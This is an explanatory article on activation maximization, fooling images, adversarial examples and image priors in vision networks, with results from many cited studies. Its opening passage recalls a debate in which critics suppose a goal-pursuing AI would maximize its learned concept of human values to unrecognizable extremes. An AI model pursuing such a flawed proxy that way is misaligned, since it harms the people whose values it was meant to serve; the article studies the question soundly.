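# Maximizing a learned concept: what feature visualization, guided generation and optimized inputs reveal

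## What does it mean to maximize a learned concept, and how does that differ from sampling?

Activation maximization is a technique for studying a trained neural network by searching for the input that makes one chosen number in the network as large as possible. When the inputs are images and the aim is to see what some part of the network responds to, researchers call it feature visualization. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) credits Erhan and colleagues with proposing the technique in 2009, and traces its inspiration to Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 discovery of a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fires strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. The resulting images often look wrong to people, even when the same network labels ordinary photographs well.

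The difference between maximizing and sampling entered the debate on AI and human values after a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a future built on human values minus one component, such as boredom, could be worthless. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replied that trained face generators do not make the comparable mistake of leaving out the nose. Critics answered that a generator draws typical faces, whereas a system pursuing a goal would search for whatever its learned concept rates highest, and they doubted that the highest-rated face would look human.

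### Networks that score and networks that generate

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. Engineers train it on labelled examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its answers mostly match the labels. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A logit is one kind of score. A score s(x) is the number a network gives an input x for one concept, unit or class, and it can also come from a unit in the middle of the network.

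Zhu and Cangelosi maximize a class's logit rather than its probability, because a search can raise the probability without finding any more of the concept. If a classifier with two classes gives "bee" a logit of 5 and "fly" a logit of 4, the probability of "bee" is 73%. Raising the bee logit to 9 increases that probability to 99.3%, but so does leaving the bee logit at 5 and lowering the fly logit to 0.

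Generative models produce new examples that resemble their training data. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent vector, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of generated images and real photographs and scores how real each one looks. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues note in *Beyond FID* that GANs can make highly realistic faces from random vectors alone. The discriminator's score could serve as a measure of how face-like an image is, but only a loose one, because training rewards the discriminator only for telling photographs from whatever the generator is producing at the time.

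A diffusion model learns to remove noise that engineers have added to images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many small steps. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far. It writes by drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating. These models all imitate a distribution of ordinary inputs, called the prior, p(x). A model trained to imitate that distribution is also called the prior.

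### Four operations on one example

People often confuse four different things one might do with a score and a prior. A small example shows how they differ. Suppose the prior is that adult heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Suppose also that a score for "tall", fitted to people's judgements of ordinary adults, rises by 0.1 for each centimetre, so that s(x) = 0.1 × (x − 170).

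Sampling means drawing an output at random with the probabilities that the prior assigns. Here that means picking an adult at random, and 95% of the time their height is between 150 and 190 cm. We can also sample from p(x | label). If the label "tall" applies to everyone 185 cm or above, draws from that group average about 189 cm, and only one in fifty exceeds 200 cm. Conditioning on a label therefore shifts the samples but keeps them within the range found among ordinary adults.

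The mode of a distribution is the single output with the highest probability or density. For heights it is 170 cm. Finding it doesn't involve the score for "tall", so the most probable adult is not the tallest, or even tall. For a single number like height, the mode is also a typical value, but in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, the most probable point can be quite unlike anything that sampling produces.

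Finding the input with the highest s(x) is activation maximization proper, and it ignores the prior altogether. The usual method is gradient ascent. The computer works out how the score would respond to a small change in each component of the input (this is the gradient), moves the input a little way in the direction that raises the score, and repeats:

x ← x + η ∂s/∂x

where η is the step size. Training a network uses nearly the same procedure, except that training changes the weights and leaves the inputs alone, while here the weights stay fixed and the input moves.

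For heights, the gradient is 0.1 everywhere, so with η = 10 each step adds one centimetre. The score has no maximum, so the search continues until it is stopped. Zhu and Cangelosi ran their image searches for 1,000 steps. Starting from 170 cm, the same number of steps would end at 1,170 cm, nearly twelve metres, only because the search stops there. For images, pixel values have limits, so a highest-scoring image exists. But the score usually has many local peaks, and gradient ascent climbs one of them, which may not be the highest.

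A more modest way to find high scores is to search a collection of real examples and keep the best. The tallest of 1,000 random adults is about 202 cm tall on average, and the tallest of a million is about 219 cm. Selection has the advantage of never leaving the prior, but the best score rises very slowly as the collection grows. Zhu and Cangelosi object that a dataset may not contain what a unit responds to most, and that real examples mix the features that cause a response with features that merely accompany them.

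The remaining operation compromises between the prior and the score by drawing from a tilted distribution, which is the prior reweighted in favour of high scores, proportional to p(x)exp(βs(x)). The number β sets the optimization strength, or how far the score can move outputs away from the prior. At β = 0 the tilted distribution is the same as the prior. At β = 1 every additional 10 cm of height multiplies a person's relative chance of being drawn by e, about 2.7. When the prior is a bell curve and the score is a straight line, the tilted distribution is a bell curve of the same width with its mean 10β cm higher.

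To say how far such a distribution has moved, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: draw outputs from the new distribution q, ask for each how many times more probable it is under q than under the old distribution p, and average the logarithms of those ratios. As a formula,

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] dx

It equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. For tilted heights, it equals β²/2 nats.

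| β | Mean height | KL divergence from the prior | Ordinary adults at least as tall as the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 cm | 0 nats | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 180 cm | 0.5 nats | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 220 cm | 12.5 nats | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 20 | 370 cm | 200 nats | about 1 in 4 × 10⁸⁸ |

Among all distributions that reach a given average score, the tilted distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the prior. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a preprint on explaining the internal units of vision networks. For example, sampling only from adults above 185 cm gives an average height of 189 cm and a KL divergence of 2.7 nats from the prior. A tilted distribution with the same average height has a KL divergence of 1.9 nats.

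If the score is the logarithm of the probability that the label applies, tilting at β = 1 is the same as sampling with the label, because by Bayes' rule it gives exactly p(x given the label). Raising β above 1 shifts probability from ordinary members of the class towards inputs to which the label applies with unusual certainty.

Many searches add a penalty R(x) for unnatural-looking inputs and maximize s(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is a form of regularization, which means using a penalty, constraint or prior to keep a search near ordinary inputs. Zhou and colleagues point out that the penalty then takes the place of the prior, and that the search returns the mode of the tilted distribution, not a sample from it. With a suitable penalty on unusual heights, the search in the example always returns 180 cm, while samples from the tilted distribution at β = 1 are centred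 on the same height but range from about 160 to 200 cm. For heights, the search loses only variety. For images, Zhou and colleagues argue, the mode can be very unrepresentative of the samples, so even a penalized search may return an image with an extreme score that resembles nothing in the natural distribution.

### Three readings of a strange result

An average height of 370 cm is far beyond anyone on record, and the score at that height is an extrapolation, because it was fitted only to ordinary adults. Suppose a rival score also rises by 0.1 per centimetre up to 200 cm, but is flat above that. The two scores agree on about 99.9% of adults, so most tests on ordinary people would not distinguish them. Tilting at β = 20 gives an average of 370 cm with the original and about 202 cm with the rival, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how the score behaves above 200 cm, where nobody checked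 it.

A maximizing output may look strange because the learned concept is wrong at its extreme and gives a high score to an input that should not have one. An example would be a classifier that gave its highest "dog" score to a tangle of fur and eyes with no animal attached. But an output can also look strange when its score is arguably right. A figure 370 cm tall would be tall, and it looks odd because no such person exists, which the score does not measure.

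The result may also be an artifact of the search. The height of 1,170 cm reflected the step budget, and a budget of 500 steps would have given 670 cm with the same score. Penalties also affect the result. Zhou and colleagues give the example of total variation, a common penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes images too smooth regardless of what the unit under study responds to. The obvious test is to keep the score fixed, change the search and see which features of the result remain.

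Zhou and colleagues ran a comparison close to this on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a large vision network. They made images with MACO, an established form of activation maximization, and with their own method, which uses a diffusion model as the prior and is designed to sample from the tilted distribution. The features responded about equally strongly to both sets, with average scores of 16.5 for MACO and 16.2 for the new method. Four raters, who did not know which method had made which images, judged how clearly each set conveyed a shared concept on a scale from 1 to 4. MACO averaged 1.92 and the new method 2.92. This was a small pilot study by the new method's inventors. Still, because both methods targeted the same features and activated them about equally, the result suggests that much of what made the MACO images hard to interpret was how they were produced.

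Both explanations can hold at once, and for images this is quite plausible. Zhu and Cangelosi observe that the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels often has large high-frequency components (fine, rapidly alternating patterns), whereas natural photographs consist mainly of low frequencies. An unconstrained search therefore fills the image with fine texture. The search is partly responsible, since representing the image differently would suppress much of the texture, but so is the network, because the texture does raise its score. Whether the network's response to this texture is a serious flaw depends partly on whether anything outside the experiment would ever push inputs toward it.

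A natural-looking result does not show that the concept was learned correctly, either. A strong prior can hide a defect as well as remove an artifact, because it keeps the output away from the inputs on which the score is wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the prior over natural images in their own method may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

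## What appears when an image is optimized for one class with no constraint?

Without a prior, the result depends only on the class score and the search method. For most image classifiers, the result is a fooling image, which is meaningless to people but which the classifier labels with high confidence.

### From random pixels to a high score

Suppose we want an image that a trained network gives a high score for "starfish". Gradient ascent can start from random pixel values. At each step, the computer runs the image through the network, works backwards through the layers to get the score's gradient for every pixel, and adjusts all the pixels at once. It stops when the score no longer rises or after a set number of steps.

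Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used nearly this method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They trained two kinds of small network without labels, on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images, and maximized the response of single hidden units. After every step they rescaled the image to match the average magnitude of the training data. With this limit, the best input for a unit in the first layer is a copy of the unit's weights. Without some such limit there is no best input, because making the image more intense always raises the unit's response.

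For deeper units, most of the nine random starts that Erhan and colleagues tried led to roughly the same pattern, although such units could have had many local peaks. They also compared maximizing with sampling by fixing a chosen unit to "on" in a network that could generate images, then drawing samples from it. The samples or their average could look like training examples, whereas the maximizing images looked more like parts of images. They suggested that the parts might describe the unit more accurately, since many other units also shape a sample.

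Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to the classes of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from the average training image, not from noise, and added a penalty on large pixel values, so neither of these early studies was strictly unconstrained. They raised the raw class score S_c, the logit, and not the softmax probability P_c, because, as with the bee and the fly, a search can raise the probability merely by lowering other scores. The gradient shows how:

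∂ ln P_c/∂x = ∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x

The first term adds evidence for the class. The sum pushes the image away from classes the network currently rates as likely. When P_c is close to one, the two terms nearly cancel and the search stalls. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability and found the results less visually prominent. Their raw-score images each combined several aspects of a class, with recognizable fragments such as dog faces and fox ears.

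### The fooling-image experiments

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeated this gradient search, maximizing the probability with no penalty. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable, but the network classified them with 99.99% confidence. Adding a penalty made the images easier to recognize and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues ran their main experiments with an evolutionary search, which needs only the network's output, not its gradient. The program keeps the best image found so far for every class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, alters it at random, and replaces the current best for any class in which the altered version scores higher. The images were encoded in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as noise and mutate independently. In the other encoding,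 a small pattern-generating network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Mutations alter this small network, so they tend to produce symmetry and repetition. People had already used the pattern encoding to breed recognizable pictures on a website, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped their results would be recognizable too.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the target network had an error rate of 0.94%. Both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, and the images looked nothing like handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the target was a version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The direct encoding reached a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 classes. The pattern encoding reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, compared with the network's median confidence of 86.7% on real photographs that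 it labelled correctly.

The low figure for the direct encoding was due more to the search than to the network. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) reran the experiment on AlexNet and obtained 25.9% with the original budget of 8,000 trial images per class. With 50,000 trial images per class and a larger population, the median was 99.9%.

Many of the pattern-encoded images contained some features of their class. The starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the search needs to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not all the features its members normally have. Many images also repeated one motif. Removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly, so the repetition had raised confidence even though it would be rare in a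 photograph.

Other networks often gave the images the same label. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, about 64% of the images made for one got the same top label from the other, compared with 0.1% by chance. Agreement was 17% to 21% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs. The optimization therefore exploited some features that separate networks share, as well as quirks of the individual network.

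One possible fix is to add a class for fooling images and retrain the network. Nguyen and colleagues did this repeatedly on MNIST, adding the latest fooling images each time, but 12 of the 14 retrained networks still classified new fooling images with a median confidence above 97%. On ImageNet, one round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the picture-breeding website into the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the pattern encoding, which helps against that search but is little evidence of how the network would respond to another.

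### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why a search can raise a score so easily. Take a linear unit, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every input moves by a small amount ε, upward if its weight is positive and downward if its weight is negative, every move raises the score. The total increase is εmn, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The increase therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε.

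A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Let the values run from 0 to 1, and let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value by 0.01 in the aligned direction raises the score by

0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 15

A change of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If each value moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is

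0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.04

The aligned change is therefore about 388 times as large as the random one. If the score is a logit and the other logits stay the same, an increase of 15 multiplies the odds of the class by about 3.3 million. That would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 99.97%.

Gradient ascent finds the aligned direction immediately because the gradient of a linear unit is its list of weights. One step with η = 1 makes exactly the move above. If positive and negative weights are scattered across the image, the change looks like faint static. If the search continues until every value reaches its limit, the image becomes a dense pattern of saturated specks and scores about 750 points higher than a plain grey image.

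Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a real linear model, which classified handwritten 3s and 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that made the correct answer less likely raised the error rate to 99%. The added pattern consists of the signs of the model's weights, but people cannot readily see its connection to 3s or 7s. An accurate model can evidently have an unrecognizable optimum even without deep layers.

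Large random values can also produce confident labels without any search. For the linear unit above, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every value typically changes the score by about 4. Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of pure noise to an MNIST network. For 98% of them, the network assigned some digit a probability above one half, with an average confidence of 93% in those cases. The test was lenient because about two thirds of the noise values lay outside the range that pixels in a digit image can take. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they added a single gradient step to random noise and obtained at least 50% confidence in a chosen class about 75% of the time.

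They concluded that the evolutionary searches of Nguyen and colleagues were overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the geometric structure of those fooling images came from the encoding. This seems right about the symmetry and much of the repetition, but it doesn't explain the orange in the starfish image, since the encoding was the same for every class.

Researchers dispute how well the linear argument describes deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of whether an image and its adversarial version, the same image after a small damaging change, lie in the same region. They didn't, and the path between them crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. A single gradient therefore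 cannot describe the whole path, and the figure of 15 should not be read as a prediction for a real network. Many small contributions can still add up when the gradient changes, and an iterative search calculates a new gradient at every step.

### Confidence on noise and behaviour on photographs

A fooling image shows that the classifier's score is unreliable for similar inputs. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that training photographs occupy. Ordinary training does nothing to lower the classifier's confidence in the rest of that region. The softmax function makes this worse, because its probabilities must add up to one even when no class fits. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the softmax in their MNIST network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, the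 error rate on noise fell from 98% to 68%.

The network does not necessarily identify starfish photographs by the patterns that fill the fooling image. Suppose a good dog detector scores photographs of dogs about 10 points higher than other photographs, and we add to it the linear unit from the previous example, with the signs of its weights chosen at random. If the pixel values in a photograph differ from mid-grey by about 0.25, the added unit typically changes the score by about 1, because its contributions mostly cancel, so few labels would change. But a search that moves every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight gains about 376 points from the added unit. The maximizing image could then consist mostly of static, although the detector barely uses static to recognize dogs.

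In real networks, the strange patterns may instead help predict labels on photographs, and we cannot tell which is the case from a fooling image alone. The colours and stitching in the pattern-encoded images suggest some overlap with what the network uses on photographs, but testing this would require varying those features in photographs and measuring the effect.

### Newer vision models

In the 2025 experiments, Gupta and colleagues extended the comparison to ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same general type as AlexNet, and to ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design now common in vision and language models. They also tried a much simpler search that starts from a black image, replaces one randomly chosen pixel value with a random number, and keeps the change only if the target probability rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

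| Search | Trials per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern encoding | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Pattern encoding | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Direct encoding | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct encoding | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| One value at a time | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The simple search changed less than 4% of the black image. It fooled ViT-B/16 most easily of the three models, even though that is the newest design. But the mean confidence it reached was only 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, so it did badly on a minority of classes, which the medians don't reflect.

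Gupta and colleagues then added a fooling class and retrained only the last layer of each network. The simple search again reached medians above 97% on all three networks, although they allowed it three times as many trials. The direct encoding failed on the retrained ResNet-50, where its median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. Retraining can therefore block one search but not another on the same network.

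*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), a further study from the same group, tested OpenCLIP and DINOv3, which turn an image into a vector instead of choosing among fixed classes. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. DINOv3, from 2025, is trained on images alone. For OpenCLIP, the score was the similarity between the image's vector and the vector for a caption such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. For DINOv3, it was the similarity between the image's vector and the average vector of 50 photographs of the class.

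Starting from a white canvas, the search changed about 440 of the image's 150,528 values for OpenCLIP and about 920 for DINOv3. People see a blank image with a few coloured dots. OpenCLIP gave these images an average similarity of 0.33 to the target caption, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class, and ranked the target first among 1,000 captions 94% of the time. DINOv3 ranked the target first 86% of the time. The same number of random edits left the target near the middle of the ranking, so the result depended on which edits the search selected. Across three sizes of DINOv3, the success rate fell from 96.5% for the smallest to 72.5% for the largest. Larger models may be somewhat more resistant, or the search may need more trials on them.

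The dots are much more specific to one model than the pattern-encoded images of 2014 were. When images made for one OpenCLIP model were shown to another, it ranked the target class first only 1.1% of the time, and DINOv3 did so 0.6% of the time. Mild compression or cropping also removed much of the effect. The search almost always failed when it started from dense random noise. Gupta and colleagues gradually blended each dotted image into a real photograph of its class. The score often dropped sharply partway, then recovered as the photograph came to dominate the mixture. They infer that dots and photographs reach a high score in different ways. The blending result is weak evidence for this, because a half-and-half mixture also fades both the dots and the photograph.

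## How do regularizers and image priors change the result?

Researchers have developed many ways to make gradient ascent produce images that look less like static and more like ordinary pictures, without changing the network. Each method also adds something of its own to the image, and with the strongest methods it is hard to tell what came from the network.

### Penalties on pixel values

The simplest device subtracts a penalty from the score. The L2 penalty, which Simonyan and colleagues used, is the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from a neutral starting colour. For a linear unit with weights w, the best image under this penalty is

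x = w / 2λ

In a linear model, increasing the penalty strength λ makes the image fainter but doesn't change its pattern. If the model's weights look like static, so does the image. In a deep network, the penalty also fades parts of the image that add little to the score, but it doesn't favour smooth shapes over static.

The total-variation penalty favours smooth shapes because it adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a search brightens a square of 100 × 100 pixels by δ. Differences arise only along the border and add 400δ to the penalty in each colour. If the search instead moves each pixel in the square up or down by δ at random, it adds about 20,000δ. The random pattern must therefore raise the score about fifty times as much as the plain square to offset its penalty.

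Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that this penalty also discourages genuine edges. Blurring the image after every step, another early method, has the same drawback. A bilateral filter keeps more of the edges because it averages neighbouring pixels only where their colours are similar.

### Random shifts and Fourier coordinates

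Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so over many steps the search raises the average score across all the shifts. The linear unit in the fooling-image example has 150,528 weights with random signs. Static that matches the weights exactly gains the full score, but after a one-pixel shift it matches them only at chance level, and the gain typically falls to about 1/388 of its original size. A bright patch 100 pixels wide still covers 99% of the same pixels after the shift. Jitter therefore favours patterns that don't depend on exact position, and random scaling and rotation favour patterns that don't depend on exact size or angle.

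*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) combined such transformations with a search in Fourier space. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, and the Fourier transform gives each wave's strength (magnitude) and the position of its crests (phase). The search adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, and a scaling factor w makes low frequencies easier to change than high ones.

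Scaling the waves by frequency changes the path of the search. With plain gradient ascent, switching from pixels to waves without scaling would produce the same sequence of images. But if the search adjusts a number z and the wave's strength is wz, the factor w enters twice, once in the gradient for z and again when z is turned back into a wave. Each step then changes the wave's strength by ηw² times the gradient for that strength, where η is the step size. If w is one divided by the frequency, a wave with 100 cycles across the image changes 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle, given equal gradients. High frequencies are still allowed and the peaks of the score stay where they were, but the search tends to reach a smoother peak or to stop before fine texture has built up.

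Zhu and Cangelosi ran a Fourier-space search with random shifts, scaling and rotation on four networks. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but MobileNet, a small convolutional network, filled the image with repeated ladybugs, while the transformer ViT-B/16 gave diffuse patterns without clear boundaries. These differences may reflect what the networks learned, but the same search may also work less well on some networks. Fel and colleagues averaged the Fourier magnitudes of ten such images for each of 1,000 classes on a vision transformer, and found far more high-frequency content than in photographs. They didn't find this excess in older networks such as VGG.

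### Dumbbells with arms attached

Even a weak prior can make an error in the learned concept visible. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and optimized images for individual classes, with the constraint that neighbouring pixels should be correlated, as they are in photographs. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

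The prior is a rule about neighbouring pixels and contains no information about arms, so the arms must have appeared because arm-like shapes raised the dumbbell score. This association is useful on the training photographs, where an arm is evidence that the object in the hand is a dumbbell. But a concept of a dumbbell should not include an arm, and a person asked to draw the best possible dumbbell would not add one.

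An unconstrained search on the same network could have used the same association without anyone noticing it in the noisy image. Regularization helped to expose a mistake here, but the example doesn't show how much the network relied on arms or whether it would fail to recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor.

### Matching the statistics of photographs

Fel and colleagues replaced the Fourier scaling with a method called MACO, which fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases. The search can then arrange fine texture freely, but it cannot use more than an average photograph contains. They fixed the magnitudes because people recognize objects mainly from phase. MACO also adds random noise and crops the image at random before each step.

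They then removed these components one at a time on FlexiViT, a vision transformer. The table reports naturalness as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares how another network represents the optimized images and real photographs. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

| Search | Class logit | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier scaling alone | 12.4 | 312.5 |
| Fourier scaling with random transformations | 3.2 | 259.0 |
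| Fixed magnitudes alone | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fixed magnitudes and noise | 8.2 | 299.2 |
| Fixed magnitudes, noise and crops | 5.1 | 208.1 |

Fixing the magnitudes had little effect on naturalness or score. The noise and the crops accounted for most of the gain in naturalness and most of the loss in score. The most natural images in this experiment scored less than half as high as the least natural ones, so for this network, the strangeness wasn't just a failure of the search to find high-scoring images.

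The constrained images depend less on the quirks of one network. Fel and colleagues tested images made for ResNetV2 on six other classifiers, which assigned the intended class to 82–97% of the MACO images and 20–64% of the Fourier images. The dotted images made for one OpenCLIP model almost never transferred to another. Smoothness and robustness to cropping seem to steer the search towards features that many networks share.

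*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the network's responses to a set of reference photographs, such as random members of a class, instead of maximizing a score. The method records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to the photographs. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions. The method then adjusts an image until the network's responses to it have a similar distribution.

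Suppose a channel detects eyes at 100 positions in an image, and a typical photograph produces a response of 4 at two positions and 0 everywhere else. Activation maximization might fill the image with eyes and produce a response of 4 at all 100. VITAL sorts both sets of responses from lowest to highest and averages the squared differences between them, which gives 15.7 here. To bring the difference to zero, the search has to remove 98 of the eyes. Sorting ignores where the eyes are, which may be one reason the method still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

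CLIP chose the correct class for 66.6% of the VITAL images generated from ResNet50, compared with 12.9% of the MACO images and 69.1% of real photographs. ResNet50 itself recognized 99.9% of the VITAL images but only 29.4% of the MACO images. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the high transfer rates that Fel and colleagues found for MACO. The two groups used different networks and settings, and each group's method did better in its own tests, so neither comparison settles how good MACO is. The 58 participants in a study also found the VITAL images easier to name, but this doesn't show whether such images help people predict a network's behaviour.

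VITAL produces realistic images, but the references determine what they contain, so the method can't show that a unit responds more strongly to something absent from the references. It can also copy features that accompany a class but don't affect its score. To limit this for internal units, Görgün and colleagues weight each response by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit under study. In one of their examples, a unit that detects animal ears takes input from channels that respond to ears and to the background, and the weighting removes the background.

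### Searching the inputs of a generator

A generator is a much stronger prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched over the generator's latent vector z instead of over pixels. The classifier scores the resulting image G(z), and the computer works out how a change in z would affect the score:

z ← z + η ∂s(G(z))/∂z

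The search can only reach images that the generator can produce. If no value of z produces static, the search can't return static, however high it would score. The resulting images were much easier for people to interpret.

The latent vector can still move to values unlike any used in the generator's training, where the generator's output may be poor. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) therefore added a prior on the latent vector. Its objective is a sum of terms for realism and terms for the desired class, and users can replace either kind without changing the other, according to *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023).

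With a generator, however, a realistic picture no longer shows that the unit's concept is realistic. Suppose a "starfish" unit responds only to orange shapes on blue. Many of the matching images that a photograph generator can make may be realistic five-armed starfish. The arms would come entirely from the generator, and the unit would give the same score to an orange blob on blue. The dumbbell result would be ambiguous too, because a generator trained on photographs of people lifting weights could add an arm that had no effect on the classifier's score.

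Fel and colleagues and Görgün and colleagues both avoid generators because nobody can tell from the image alone what the generator contributed and what the unit did. One remedy is to edit the picture, for example by removing an arm of the starfish, and see whether the score falls. Weaker constraints reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image might have to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs to reveal a spurious feature the network uses.

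### Sampling instead of maximizing

Zhou and colleagues argue that searching for a single best image causes part of the problem, even with a good prior, because a mode need not resemble the samples. Their example is a bell curve in many dimensions, with independent coordinates that each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mode has every coordinate at 0. In 1,000 dimensions, samples lie about 32 from the mode, and the probability that a sample falls within half that distance is less than 1 in 10⁶¹. Small errors in the search don't help, because they leave the result near the mode. The example proves that a mode can be unrepresentative, but how far this explains any particular strange image has to be tested empirically.

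Collecting the highest-scoring photographs from a dataset avoids unnatural images, but Zhou and colleagues also criticize this method because it imposes a hard threshold, requiring every example to score above some value m. A soft constraint requires only that the average score reach a target, which leads to the tilted distribution.

With a hard threshold, many of the examples only just qualify. Among adults above 185 cm, 18% are within one centimetre of the threshold, and among adults above 200 cm, 28% are. A small change in the threshold can therefore replace many of the examples and make a unit appear to respond to something else. In a tilted distribution with the same average height as the adults above 185 cm, only about 6% of those above 185 cm are between 185 and 186 cm. Changing the target also shifts the probabilities gradually and never excludes anyone.

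Zhou and colleagues tested both constraints on a two-dimensional toy prior made of four equal clusters of points around the corners of a square. The score depends only on a point's direction from the centre, and ranges from 0 towards one corner to 8 towards the opposite corner, with an average of 4. They adjusted the threshold and the tilt to give the same average score, then measured how far each resulting distribution was from the prior in total variation distance. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and is unrelated to the pixel penalty of the same name. They also measured how much each distribution changed when they raised the target by 0.08.

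| Average score | Distance from prior, hard | Distance from prior, soft | Change after raising target, hard | Change after raising target, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The soft constraint stayed closer to the prior and was more stable at every level, but the advantage was moderate. At an average score of 7, even the tilted distribution had moved about half of its probability.

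Another toy experiment compared retrieval of top examples, optimization with a penalty, and a diffusion sampler aimed at the tilted distribution. The sampler stayed closest to the prior. But the penalty favoured points higher on the vertical axis, which is unrelated to the four clusters. The poor result for optimization therefore shows the effect of a badly chosen penalty, and is only weak evidence about penalties that researchers designed for images.

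### The DINOv3 experiments

To apply the soft constraint to images, Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as the prior. At every denoising step, the model predicts the finished image, and the method nudges the unfinished image in the direction that would raise the prediction's chosen score. This is an approximation, because exact sampling from the tilted distribution would need a different correction at each noise level, which nobody knows how to calculate in general. The nudges also stop once the score passes a cap. So the proof that the ideal procedure samples from the tilted distribution does not fully cover the procedure that produced the images.

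The scores came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites one layer's activity as a small number of active features from a long list. Researchers use these features because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In a pilot test, Zhou and colleagues used the same sampler to make images for 100 features and 100 ordinary units, and the language model GPT-5.4 rated their clarity on the human raters' four-point scale. The features averaged 2.90 and the units 2.24. Some images may therefore be unclear because of what was maximized, not because of the search or the prior.

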